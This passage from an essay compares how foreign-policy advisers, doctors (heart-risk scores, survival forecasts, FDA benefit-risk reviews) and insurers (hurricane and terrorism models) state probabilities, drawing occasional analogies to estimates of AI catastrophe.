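Friedman's book responds to three kinds of opponent. "Agnostics" think that judgements about war and diplomacy are too unreliable to be worth stating. Friedman replies that if nobody can say whether one policy is more likely to succeed than another, nobody can criticise any policy. "Rejectionists" accept that probabilities make sense in theory but expect them to backfire in practice, and the experiments mainly address this objection. "Cynics" think that officials stay vague to protect themselves or to sell a policy. After talking to hundreds of practitioners, Friedman believes that this is uncommon except among pundits and at the highest levels of government. The exception for the highest levels matters because leaders there decide whether to go to war or halt the development of a technology.

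Vague language also lets advisers avoid the most important question, which is how likely a policy is to succeed. When General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009, he told Obama that they offered "the best prospect for success". The policy with the best prospects can still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

Brian Rathbun, in a review quoted on Friedman's website, ranked *War and Chance* as the best book of its kind since Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasts. Purdue (2019), in Times Higher Education, doubted that numbers would change much and asked whether the method would simply replace "very likely" with 80%. Purdue suggested that knowing more about the history of Indochina or the divisions in Iraqi society might have prevented more mistakes. Reed, an air force major, complained in another review that Friedman proposes standards for foreign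 policy advice without specifying who should adopt them, when or how.

A CIA officer reviewed *War and Chance* for the agency's journal under the pen name Heard (2019). Heard agrees that Obama's advisers had implied odds of about two in three, and that policymakers who ask for numbers should know how to use them or have someone at hand who does. But Heard thinks the book is "curiously devoid" of the competition and politics of real policymaking. Leaders also have to consider existing commitments, rival departments, voters and competing ideas of the national interest, so a better estimate of the odds is useful but not enough to decide on. Heard also points out that policymakers misremember their history in their own favour, so a president's complaint about confusing advice is weak evidence that clearer numbers would have helped.

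The two disagree less than the review implies. Friedman writes that assessing probabilities is necessary for a good decision but not sufficient, since someone still has to weigh the costs and benefits. They still disagree about how often unclear odds are the real obstacle.

The Bay of Pigs gives Heard some support, even though it is one of Friedman's main examples. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said soon afterwards that he had known the chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work, but had believed that the United States would never get a better opportunity to overthrow Fidel Castro. A figure of 30% might have changed Kennedy's mind, but McNamara would have learned nothing new from it.

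## Medicine: heart-disease scores, survival forecasts and drug approval

Doctors also advise people on single high-stakes decisions, and some rely on percentages every day. A British GP will offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a healthy person whose calculated risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years is at least 10%. Many doctors are far less willing to tell dying patients how long they have left. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studies many percentages before it approves a drug, but has declined to combine them into a single score.

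### From Framingham to a ten-year risk

In 1948 American researchers began to examine 5,209 adults in Framingham, Massachusetts. They re-examined them every two years and recorded who developed heart disease. By 1961 they had found that people with high blood pressure or high cholesterol developed it more often.

A doctor still had to combine these findings for one patient. The obvious method is to find earlier patients like this one and count how many fell ill, but the researcher soon runs out of people. Dividing the town by seven factors, each at three levels, makes 3⁷ or 2,187 groups, with two or three people in each on average. In 1967 Jeanne Truett, Jerome Cornfield and William Kannel used an equation instead:

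*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇))

Each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age, blood pressure or cigarettes a day, and each *b* is a weight that the researchers estimated from the Framingham records. The weighted sum can be any number, and the rest of the formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The equation can therefore give a risk for a combination of factors that hardly anyone in the study had, provided the factors combine in real patients as they do in the formula. Later versions gave the risk over ten years, and by the late 1990s a doctor could work it out by adding up points from a table.

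Researchers test such an equation on people whose records they did not use to build it. They check its calibration and its discrimination. To measure discrimination, they pair people who fell ill with people who didn't and count how often the one who fell ill had the higher score. Guessing would get 50%. Sadiya Khan and colleagues built PREVENT, the current American set of equations, from the records of over three million people and tested it on another three million. It gets about 79% for women and 76% for men, so in more than a fifth of pairs the person who stayed healthy had the higher score.

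### Tying treatment to a percentage

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England. In 2014 it lowered the threshold at which doctors should offer a statin from a 20% to a 10% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its 2025 quality standard, *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification*, still uses the 10% threshold. Doctors calculate the risk with QRISK3, an equation for people aged 25 to 84. NICE notes that QRISK3 can overestimate the risk if doctors leave fields blank.

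NICE's *Resource impact report* (2023) describes a recommendation that British doctors not rule out a statin just because a patient's score is below the 10% threshold. They can still prescribe one if the patient has an informed preference for it or if the score may be too low.

American doctors use several risk thresholds. The 2026 cholesterol guideline replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT, according to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The new bands of ten-year risk come from Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026).

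| Category | With the older equations | With PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 5% | below 3% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more |

A percentage is useful here because a doctor can use it to calculate what treatment would achieve. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and a drug cuts that by a quarter, to 7.5%. The risk falls by 2.5 percentage points, so doctors have to treat 40 such patients for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke (1 / 0.025 = 40). The drug reduces the number of those 40 who have one from four to three. The other 36 would have been fine anyway, and nobody can tell which patient benefited.

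The answer depends heavily on how well the drug works. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported a NICE estimate that if 1,000 people with a 5% risk take a statin, about 20 will avoid heart disease or a stroke. That is one in 50, and it implies the drug cuts the risk by 40% rather than a quarter.

| Ten-year risk | People treated to prevent one event, if the drug cuts risk by a quarter | If it cuts risk by 40% |
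|---|---|---|
| 3% | 133 | 83 |
| 5% | 80 | 50 |
| 10% | 40 | 25 |
| 20% | 20 | 13 |

This arithmetic doesn't determine where the threshold should be, so a committee has to decide. Treating 50 people to help one may be reasonable with a cheap pill that most people tolerate, but would be absurd with a dangerous operation. The committee can also move the threshold without revising its estimate of anyone's risk, as NICE did in 2014.

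The 2026 American guideline also considers risk over 30 years. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more Americans were eligible for statins than under the previous guideline. Researchers reached this estimate by applying the new rules to survey data on 10,383 people, chosen to represent 233 million adults. The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised 30-year one. Longer forecasts are harder to check, because people whose 30-year outcomes are known were first examined at least 30 years ago, when more people smoked and fewer took statins.

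### When the equations gave too high a risk

British doctors at first used the Framingham equations, which came from one American town. In 2003 Peter Brindle and colleagues compared the equations' forecasts with what happened to 6,643 middle-aged British men over ten years. The equations forecast that 16.0% of the men would develop coronary heart disease, but 10.2% did. If the same error applied to a man with a calculated risk of 10%, his true risk would be about 6.4%, and doctors would have to treat 63 such men, rather than 40, to prevent one event.

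British researchers responded by building a more accurate equation, QRISK, from the records of British general practices, and NICE later adopted it in place of the earlier one.

The American correction was slower and more contentious. In 2013 the main heart associations introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations and a 7.5% risk threshold for considering a statin. Within days, Paul Ridker and Nancy Cook reported that the equations overestimated risk by 75% to 150% in three large groups. Defenders replied that these were unusually healthy volunteers, and that some had started taking statins during the study, which would have lowered the number of heart attacks. Andrew DeFilippis and colleagues tested the equations on another group in 2015 and found that they again overestimated risk, predicting about 9% when the actual rate was 5%.

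The associations kept the equations in use while the argument went on, and told doctors to use the score to start a conversation with the patient. Khan and colleagues published PREVENT in 2023, and the cholesterol guideline adopted it three years later. PREVENT gives a risk about 40–50% lower than the older equations for the same person, according to Guideline Central. A patient whose old score was 8% would score between 4% and 5% on PREVENT.

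The guideline lowered its thresholds for treatment. Under the old ones, millions of people would have stopped qualifying. Guideline Central gives two reasons for starting at 3%. Roughly as many Americans have a PREVENT score of at least 3% as had an old score of at least 5%, and in trials the benefits of statins exceeded the harms for people with a risk of 3% or more. The second reason is much better, since the first would justify almost any threshold that kept prescriptions steady. Both show that the right threshold depends on how risk is estimated. A law that banned AI models with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would mean little unless it also specified who calculates that chance and how.

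Heart researchers, unlike the Defense Intelligence Agency, kept records of outcomes, so they knew within a few years that their percentages were too high and by roughly how much.

### How long a dying patient has left

Forecasts of death are more personal. The patient is often in the room, and the doctor usually relies on judgement rather than an equation.

*Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) measured how good that judgement is. In 1996 the researchers telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient had to live. The doctors gave their estimates to the researchers, not to the patients, and refused in only 18 of 504 cases. The researchers could compare the estimate with the date of death for 468 patients. They counted an estimate as accurate if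 the patient lived for between 67% and 133% of the forecast time.

By that standard, 20% of the forecasts were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. Half of the patients died within 24 days. On average, the forecasts were 5.3 times as long as actual survival.

The 5.3 figure exaggerates the doctors' error because very short survivals have a large effect on an average of ratios. If a doctor forecasts 30 days and the patient dies after two, the ratio is 15. The average overestimate was 795% among patients who died within a month, but 71% among those who lived for more than six months. Still, the share of accurate estimates rose only to 34% when Christakis and Lamont accepted any survival from half to double the forecast.

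The most experienced doctors were the most accurate. Doctors who had known the patient longer made more errors, perhaps because they had a greater stake in the outcome. Christakis and Lamont suggest asking a second, less involved doctor. Friedman and Zeckhauser had a similar worry about the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit.

The form of the question may also affect doctors' forecasts. In a commentary on this research, Zhong and Lynn point out that families may not regard the difference between two days and four as a serious error. They describe SUPPORT, a large study in which doctors estimated seriously ill hospital patients' chances of surviving for two months and for six. Compared with a statistical model, the doctors' six-month estimates showed no obvious bias in either direction. Other researchers have read SUPPORT as evidence that doctors are too pessimistic. Either way, the strong optimism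 found in Chicago did not appear when doctors estimated probabilities for a different group of patients. A doctor can express uncertainty by giving "a 40% chance of living for two months", but saying "about three months" requires choosing one date from a wide range.

### What doctors would tell the patient

Many patients would not have heard even these estimates. *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (Lamont and Christakis, 2001) used the same telephone survey but looked only at the cancer patients. The interviewer asked for the doctor's best estimate and then, after about two minutes of other questions, asked what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on a specific figure. Doctors answered both questions for 300 patients.

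| What the doctor would tell the patient | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| The doctor's own estimate | 37% |
| A longer time | 28% |
| A shorter time | 12% |
| No specific time | 23% |

The median patient lived for 26 days. The median estimate that doctors gave the researchers was 75 days, and the median they would have given patients was 90. By these medians, the doctors' honest mistakes added about 49 days and deliberate overstatement added about 15. Even a completely frank forecast would usually have been badly wrong.

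The survey asked what doctors would do in a hypothetical conversation, so they may behave differently with real patients. Some may also have forgotten their first answer. Lamont and Christakis think forgetting probably doesn't explain much, because only two minutes had passed and most of the changes were optimistic.

Doctors whose confidence in their own estimate was below 50% had more than four times the odds of giving no figure rather than a frank one. The most experienced quarter of doctors had nearly three times the odds of doing so. They may have learned to distrust such forecasts, and may also have learned in medical school to keep bad news from patients. Lamont, quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients*, recalled that forty years earlier many doctors would not even tell patients they had cancer.

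### The doctors' reasons

Lamont and Christakis didn't ask the Chicago doctors for their reasons, but an earlier postal survey had asked American internists how they felt about prognosis. *Attitude and Self-reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists* (Christakis and Iwashyna, 1998) is based on replies from 697 of the 1,311 doctors surveyed. About 60% found it stressful to make predictions, 80% thought patients expected too much certainty, and 90% believed doctors should avoid being too specific.

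Intelligence analysts had much the same worries about false precision and blame. But Christakis and Iwashyna also asked about diagnosis, and the comparison suggests that the fear of blame is less important than it seemed.

| Doctors who agreed | Diagnosis | Prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| "My training was inadequate" | 7% | 57% |
| "After an error, patients might lose confidence in me" | 88% | 50% |
| "After an error, colleagues might lose confidence in me" | 81% | 29% |

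(The wording of the statements is shortened.) Doctors expected much more blame for a wrong diagnosis than for a wrong prognosis, but they diagnose all day because they can't treat a patient otherwise. They can usually avoid giving a prognosis, and 44% said they generally waited for the patient to ask. Their training also differed greatly, since medical schools taught these doctors to diagnose but left most of them to work out forecasting for themselves.

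Some doctors also believe that a prognosis can make itself come true, a belief Christakis examines in *Prognostication and Bioethics*. A patient who hears "two months" might give up, or the doctor might stop a treatment that would have helped. Forecasts of AI catastrophe could have the opposite effect, because a government that believes a high estimate may act to prevent the disaster. In both cases the forecast changes the outcome it predicts, which makes it harder to score and gives the forecaster a reason to say something other than what they believe.

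Vague words were no safer than numbers, because people understood them differently. Christakis and Iwashyna asked how many weeks a patient should have left when doctors say "terminal". The answers ranged from 1 to 75, with clusters around 8 and 24. This disagreement was wider than the one Sherman Kent found over "serious possibility". Whether a doctor calls a patient terminal can determine whether that patient gets hospice care.

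The statistical models from SUPPORT predicted survival somewhat better than doctors did. But when researchers gave doctors computed prognoses for their own patients, together with information on what the patients wanted, the doctors did not change how they cared for patients at the end of life. Heart scores come with a guideline for what to do at 10%, whereas the SUPPORT forecasts had no such rule, so a doctor could read a forecast and carry on as before. The missing rule is probably not the whole explanation, since offering a statin is also much easier than telling someone they are dying.

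### Why the FDA turned down a single score

The FDA has to judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that wants approval submits trials showing how often the drug helped or harmed patients. Regulators are comfortable with such frequencies, and European regulators even tie words like "common" to fixed ranges in drug leaflets. The dispute is over whether to combine the numbers for benefits and harms.

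Mussen and colleagues proposed a way of doing so in *A quantitative approach to benefit-risk assessment of medicines*. They used multi-criteria decision analysis, in which assessors list a drug's good and bad effects, score the drug on each, give each effect a weight for its importance, and add up the results. As a simplified example, suppose that among 1,000 patients a drug prevents 20 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds. If a stroke counts as 1 and a bleed as *w*, then

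net benefit = 20 − 10*w*

The drug passes if *w* is below 2 and fails if it is above 2. The 20 and the 10 come from the trial, but no trial can establish whether a bleed is half as bad as a stroke or twice as bad.

This is the FDA's main objection. Its *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013) describes the judgements behind such weights as "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and argues that a complex model would hide them from anyone trying to follow the regulator's reasoning. The agency also argues that a model suits yes-or-no decisions, whereas many of its own are conditional. It might approve a drug only for patients who have not responded to other treatments, or only with a prominent warning.

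The agency therefore adopted a written table. For each drug, as the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains, reviewers fill in four rows:

- the condition and how serious it is
- the treatments that already exist
- the drug's benefits
- its risks, and how doctors could manage them

The reviewers set out the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in the other. They then weigh everything together in words in a final passage. Companies may submit further calculations, including a combined score, and these may inform the decision but do not determine it.

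The argument about hidden judgements also counts against the FDA. An official who approves the drug in the example has decided that a bleed is less than twice as bad as a stroke, whether or not anyone writes that down. A critic can change *w* in the equation and see how the result changes, but has to guess at the weight behind a page of prose. The Niskanen Center (2017), an American think tank, complained to the agency that the framework was systematic but left the standards for approval unclear. The FDA has a stronger argument when it comes to conditional decisions. A score for the drug as a whole would not tell officials which warning or restriction would make it acceptable, although they could score each option separately if they accepted many more debatable weights.

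The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project work package 2 report* identified three methods that could express the whole balance of benefits and risks as a number, but concluded that words might be enough for simpler decisions. The agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project work package 3 report* found that when European regulators field-tested the modelling, participants gave favourable answers, on average, to all 20 questions about the sessions. Like the DIA's 1976 survey of its readers, this is evidence that participants found the numbers helpful, but it doesn't establish that they made better decisions.

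Pink Sheet's *Benefit-Risk Math*, a trade press report on a 2019 meeting, says that several large drug companies had pressed the FDA for over a decade for a formula to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, and that the agency had changed its procedures but not its basic method. Companies spend years on a drug before they learn the agency's decision, so a published formula would be valuable to them. It would also give them a target to aim for and a reason to argue for favourable weights.

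Asking patients can make the weights less arbitrary. The FDA accepts studies of the trade-offs patients would make between a drug's effects, and for medical devices it accepts both qualitative and quantitative evidence of this kind, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices*. If most patients would accept two bleeds to avoid one stroke, officials have a better basis for *w* than their own opinion. The method helps less when the people who bear the risk are not those who benefit, as may happen with AI.

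The written approach is becoming routine. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (August 2026) described a plan for the FDA to build what it has learned about benefit-risk assessment into its ordinary reviews.

### The average and the patient

The FDA acknowledges that its judgement about a whole population can conflict with what is best for an individual patient. If a drug would do more harm than good overall, and nobody can identify the patients it would help, the agency will refuse to approve it even when some patients would take the risk.

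Doctors have argued since the 1830s about whether statistics on groups should guide the treatment of individuals. In 1835 the surgeon Jean Civiale presented the Academy of Sciences in Paris with figures on two treatments for bladder stones. Roughly one patient in five had died after surgeons cut out the stone, compared with a few in a hundred after Civiale's method of crushing it inside the bladder. The academy's commission, whose members included the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, was unconvinced. It argued that statistics strip people of their individuality, while a doctor always treats an individual.

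Two years later the Academy of Medicine debated the "numerical method" of Pierre Louis, who had counted what happened to pneumonia patients and found that bloodletting helped much less than doctors believed. Benigno Risueño d'Amador objected that doctors could use such counts to predict how many patients would die but not which ones. Louis replied that doctors who write that a treatment "often" works are also counting, but carelessly.

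Jules Gavarret, who had studied under Poisson, accepted in 1840 that many medical averages were worthless, but blamed small numbers rather than averages as such. For a death rate *p* among *n* patients, Gavarret gave a margin of error of

2√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 20 of 100 patients die, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true death rate could be from 9% to 31%. If 200 of 1,000 die, the margin is less than four points. The larger sample gives a much more precise estimate of the average but still doesn't identify which patients will die.

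In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a simple formula, on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend or which students would do well. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues did the same in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies.

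Meehl also rejected the claim that probabilities mean nothing in a single case. Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. Anyone would agree that the choice matters, even though there will be only one shot. The player cannot know what will happen, but how often each gun would fire is still the best reason for choosing one over the other.

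The objection is much stronger when the doctor knows something that the formula leaves out. Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday. A formula would give a high chance of a visit this week, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. NICE allows for such cases by letting doctors treat a patient whose score seems too low. But experts think they have found such exceptions too often. If they were usually right, they would have beaten the formulas in more of the studies.

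People who expect an AI catastrophe are in effect claiming a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overruling a formula, because they think AI differs from past technologies in a way that makes the reassuring record irrelevant. They may be right. Meehl's results don't prove them wrong, because those results come from fields with a working formula and many known outcomes. A hospital can check its doctors' exceptions by recording what happens to the patients for whom they overrule the score. The same check isn't possible for AI catastrophe, because there is only one case and no agreed score.

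## Insurance: hurricane models, terrorism and AI exclusions

Sixteen years after the doctors' debate in Paris, British actuaries told a committee of Parliament that fixed rules could not replace their judgement. Actuaries calculate what an insurer should charge and how much money it must keep for future claims, so they were comfortable with numbers. The historian Theodore Porter tells their story in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a book about why experts adopt public calculations and often try to avoid them.

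### Actuaries who asked for trust

Parliament had good reason to regulate life insurers. A life insurer collects premiums for decades before most of the claims arrive, so a fraudulent or incompetent one can look solvent for years. According to *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004), 47 companies provisionally registered to sell life insurance in Britain in 1845, and none still existed in 1887. Charles Dickens's *Martin Chuzzlewit* features a fraudulent insurer called the Anglo-Bengalee Disinterested Loan and Life Assurance Company.

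When the committee asked in 1853 about the accuracy of the companies' financial reports, Samuel Ingall replied, "I think the best security is the character of the parties giving them." William Farr assured the members that "actuaries are gentlemen". The actuaries also argued that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors", according to Porter's book, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024). A decade earlier Charles Ansell had worried that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the business.

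The actuaries had a good point about uniform errors, because if every company has to use the same table of death rates and the table is wrong, they may all fail together. But the actuaries were also protecting their independence, and the fate of the companies registered in 1845 suggests that good character was not much of a safeguard. *In Numbers We Trust*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the actuaries wanted to avoid alarming the public, which too much openness might have done.

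Porter argues that experts adopt public numbers mainly when outsiders distrust them. Weaker professions have to show their workings because they lack the trust that would let them keep relying on judgement. In *Theodore Porter*, the historian's profile on UCLA's website, he describes systematic calculation as a response to public suspicion of elites and, to some extent, of experts too. One of the book's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to justify its dams and waterways to Congress while railway companies and a rival agency attacked its plans, and which developed increasingly detailed rules for comparing costs with benefits. *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (Christianity Today, 1997) quotes Porter as attributing the method's spread to "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust".

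The thesis explains why people demand numbers, but not whether those numbers are good. The Corps and its rival, the Bureau of Reclamation, each produced calculations that suited its own projects. Still, an outsider could follow the rules and dispute a particular benefit or cost.

P(doom) estimates have no such rules, so an official who hears Evan Hubinger's 10% has to trust Hubinger, much as Ingall asked Parliament to trust the actuaries. If Porter is right, people who distrust AI researchers won't accept a percentage unless it comes with a method they can check.

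### From a storm to a probability

Insurers now have such a method for hurricanes. A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of many possible disasters that yields a probability for each size of insured loss. Karen Clark founded the first company to sell one, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), in 1987. Clark explains in Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that the models all have the same four parts:

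- a large set of possible storms, with their probabilities
- the wind or other hazard at each insured building
- the damage, based on what it would cost to replace the building
- the payment the insurer owes under its policies

Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild, and the wind there reaches 130 miles per hour in one simulated storm. If engineers expect a house of that type to lose a quarter of its value at that speed, the damage is $100,000. If the owner has to pay the first $8,000, the insurer pays $92,000. The computer repeats this calculation for every house the insurer covers and adds up the insurer's payments to get the loss from that storm.

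It then repeats this for thousands of simulated years, some with several storms and some with none. If an insurer loses at least $5 billion to a single storm in 100 of 10,000 simulated years, the probability of such a loss is 1% a year, and insurers call $5 billion the "1-in-100-year loss".

If the risk of a "1-in-100-year loss" is 1% every year, the chance of at least one is 26% during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰) and 63% over a century. People can easily misread the phrase as meaning that such losses arrive a century apart, or that a company is safe for 99 years after one.

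The first two columns of this table give Clark's 2022 estimates of hurricane losses across the American insurance industry. The other two follow from them if each year is independent of the last.

| Insured loss of at least | Average frequency | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | every 2 years | 50% | 99.9% |
| $20 billion | every 5 years | 20% | 89% |
| $40 billion | every 10 years | 10% | 65% |
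| $150 billion | every 100 years | 1% | 10% |

An insurer uses the rare losses to decide how much money to hold and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. It also needs the average loss over all the simulated years to set premiums. Verisk, the insurance data company that now owns AIR's models, put that average at $171 billion a year for natural catastrophes worldwide in 2026, including $117 billion in the United States. Insurance Thought Leadership explains that this is what insurers should be ready to absorb over the long term, not a forecast for the next year.

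These probabilities have much better support than a p(doom), because the American hurricane record goes back to 1900 and engineers can inspect damaged houses. They still depend on judgement, because modellers have to adjust the old record for changes in the climate. Clark's company estimates that warming of 1.1°C has raised hurricane wind speeds by about 2.75%, and that insured losses are 11% higher as a result.

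### The fax after Hurricane Andrew

By 1992 AIR had been selling its hurricane model for five years and had about 30 clients, most of them reinsurers in London. Most American insurers ignored the model and estimated possible losses from their own past claims, or with rules of thumb such as a fixed percentage of the value they insured in an area.

Past claims were reassuring because few large hurricanes had struck in the previous two decades. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for AIR, write that no disaster anywhere had cost insurers more than $1 billion until Hurricane Hugo in 1989. The population density of the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990, so insurers' old claims came from storms that had hit a much less populated coast.

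Insurers had also stopped collecting the information that might have warned them. Earlier insurers marked the buildings they covered with pins on maps to see whether too many were in the path of one fire or storm, but the work was slow, and most companies had given it up by the 1970s. Clark recalls in Johnson (2017), *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*, that insurers typically managed their business by the premiums they collected and sent reinsurers no data on the properties. Even an executive who believed in the model would have had trouble running it on the company's own policies.

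Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Within hours AIR ran the storm through its model and faxed its clients an estimate that insured losses could reach $13 billion, more than three times the cost of Hugo. Reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage", Bill Churney told Business Insurance in *Hurricane Andrew impacted how industry models catastrophe risks*. One client bet Clark £5 that losses would not exceed $6 billion. "We were not 100% confident," Clark said in Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022).

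Months later, the final figure was $15.5 billion. AIR's estimate was 16% too low, while the client who made the bet was wrong by a factor of at least two and a half. The storm contributed to the insolvency of 11 insurers and badly weakened about 30 more. Reinsurers began to demand data on insured property, at first by county, and rating agencies and regulators wanted estimates of catastrophe losses. Within a few years, a large insurer could hardly operate without a model.

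This is mostly the modellers' own account. AIR already knew Andrew's path and strength when it sent the fax, so the fax tested only how well the model calculated the loss from a known storm, not the model's estimate of how often such storms occur. Someone who expected a loss like Andrew's every 20 years could have sent the same fax as someone who expected one every 200.

Clark had to argue for the frequency separately. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992), she pointed out that Andrew was about as intense as Hugo had been three years earlier. The main difference was that Andrew struck Dade County, which had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina, where Hugo hit. Andrew was therefore less unusual than insurers thought. AIR's catalogue of simulated storms already contained some that would cost over $40 billion in Florida.

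Insurers changed their minds because of a disaster that most of them survived. A moderate AI accident might have a similar effect on governments. It would be limited as evidence in the same way, because it would show how much damage a certain failure does but reveal little about the chance of a much worse one.

### Florida and California check the models

Once insurers trusted the models, they wanted to use them to justify higher premiums. Homeowners then had to pay premiums based on calculations they couldn't see. Clark herself has described traditional models as "essentially black boxes", in which a user enters the properties and receives loss estimates but can't change the assumptions.

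In 1995, Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to vet hurricane models. Its members include actuaries, a meteorologist, a structural engineer, a statistician and a computer scientist. A modelling company submits its model under published standards, and a team of specialists visits the company to inspect the parts it keeps secret. Some tests compare the model with past storms. Others check only that the results make sense, for example that the insurer's expected payments fall when homeowners accept a larger deductible. The commission then votes on whether to accept the model. Insurers can use only accepted hurricane models to justify their home premiums.

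Florida also paid a team led by a state university to build a public model, so that officials would have a figure that no private vendor controlled.

The commission can't confirm that a model's 1-in-100-year loss is right, because nobody has enough centuries of comparable records. Models that it has accepted can give quite different losses for the same houses. Homeowners can fairly ask who produced a number that raises their bills, how they produced it, and who checked it, and the commission gives them an answer. The number became legitimate for setting those bills while people still disagreed about its accuracy.

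California took much longer to accept models for wildfires. In 1988 its voters gave the state the power to reject rises in home and car insurance premiums. Regulators let insurers use models for earthquakes, but for wildfires they insisted on an average of at least 20 years of past losses. Consumer groups defended this rule because anyone could check it, and because they didn't trust secret models that insurers paid for.

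The average of past losses is a poor basis for setting premiums for rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a fire that costs insurers $10 billion. Insurers should collect $100 million a year to cover it. But there is an 82% chance that no such fire occurs in 20 years, and then the average loss over that period is zero. If one fire does occur, the average is $500 million a year, five times too much. An insurer that sets premiums this way will almost always charge the wrong amount, though everyone can see how it calculated the figure.

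After enormous fires in 2017 and 2018, several insurers cut back in California, and State Farm stopped selling new home policies there in 2023. In December 2024 the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, issued a rule that allows insurers to use wildfire models if the state reviews them first. In return, insurers that use them have to write more policies for homeowners in fire-prone areas, generally aiming for 85% of their statewide market share. The state finished its first review, of a Verisk model, in July 2025. The models had improved over the years, but the loss of insurers was probably the stronger reason for the change.

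### Where the models failed

Hurricane Katrina broke the flood defences of New Orleans in 2005. Modellers had concentrated on wind damage, and their first estimates were far below the eventual insured loss of about $40 billion. Simulating more storms wouldn't have fixed the error, which came from what the modellers had left out.

Risk Management Solutions (RMS), AIR's main competitor, thought the long-term record understated the current danger. In October 2005 it consulted four hurricane scientists about the next five years, and in 2006 it raised its estimate of yearly losses in Florida and along the Gulf Coast by about 40%. No major hurricane then struck the United States until 2017. The quiet spell may have been luck, so it doesn't prove the scientists were wrong. But insurers who had paid more for reinsurance were understandably annoyed. Florida's standards required hurricane frequencies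 to be based on the long-term record, so insurers there couldn't use the five-year forecast to justify home premiums. Reinsurers could, because the state didn't control their prices.

The RMS forecast resembled p(doom) more than any other part of hurricane modelling did, because it relied on a few specialists' opinions about a future that might differ from the past. Florida kept the forecast out of its rules, although the state accepted everything else that a good model needed.

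By 2022 many reinsurers had grown sceptical of the models and were multiplying the modelled losses by their own crude adjustment factors. Clark accepts that insurers have not always welcomed updates, because the numbers can change dramatically without enough explanation. Yet hardly anyone went back to estimating hurricane losses from premiums, since reinsurers who distrusted the models' results could still find them a better starting point than the alternatives.

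### Terrorism after September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging for it. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion. Reinsurers then withdrew, and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from commercial policies.

Insurers had just learned that the possible losses were huge, but they had no good way to estimate how often such losses would occur. Unlike hurricanes, terrorists can respond to new defences by picking another target, which makes past attacks a poor guide. Modelling companies still produced terrorism models. AIR, for example, asked former intelligence and law-enforcement officials to judge likely targets and methods. But insurers tended to rely more on simpler calculations of how much they would owe if a bomb of a certain size went off at a certain address.

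Britain had faced the same problem after the IRA bombed London's financial district in 1992 and 1993, and insurers set up Pool Re, a shared reinsurance fund with government support. The US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to paying part of the losses from a large attack. Under the terms in force since 2020, an insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its relevant yearly premiums. If the industry's total losses exceed $200 million, the government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a limit of $100 billion.

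Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and receives $2 billion in claims after an attack. It pays the first $200 million. The government covers 80% of the other $1.8 billion, or $1.44 billion, and the insurer pays the remaining $360 million. The insurer therefore pays $560 million in total, a serious loss but not a ruinous one.

The government charges no premium in advance for this protection, but it may recover its money later through a surcharge on commercial policies. The programme can therefore work without an agreed probability of attack, though taxpayers carry a risk that nobody has priced.

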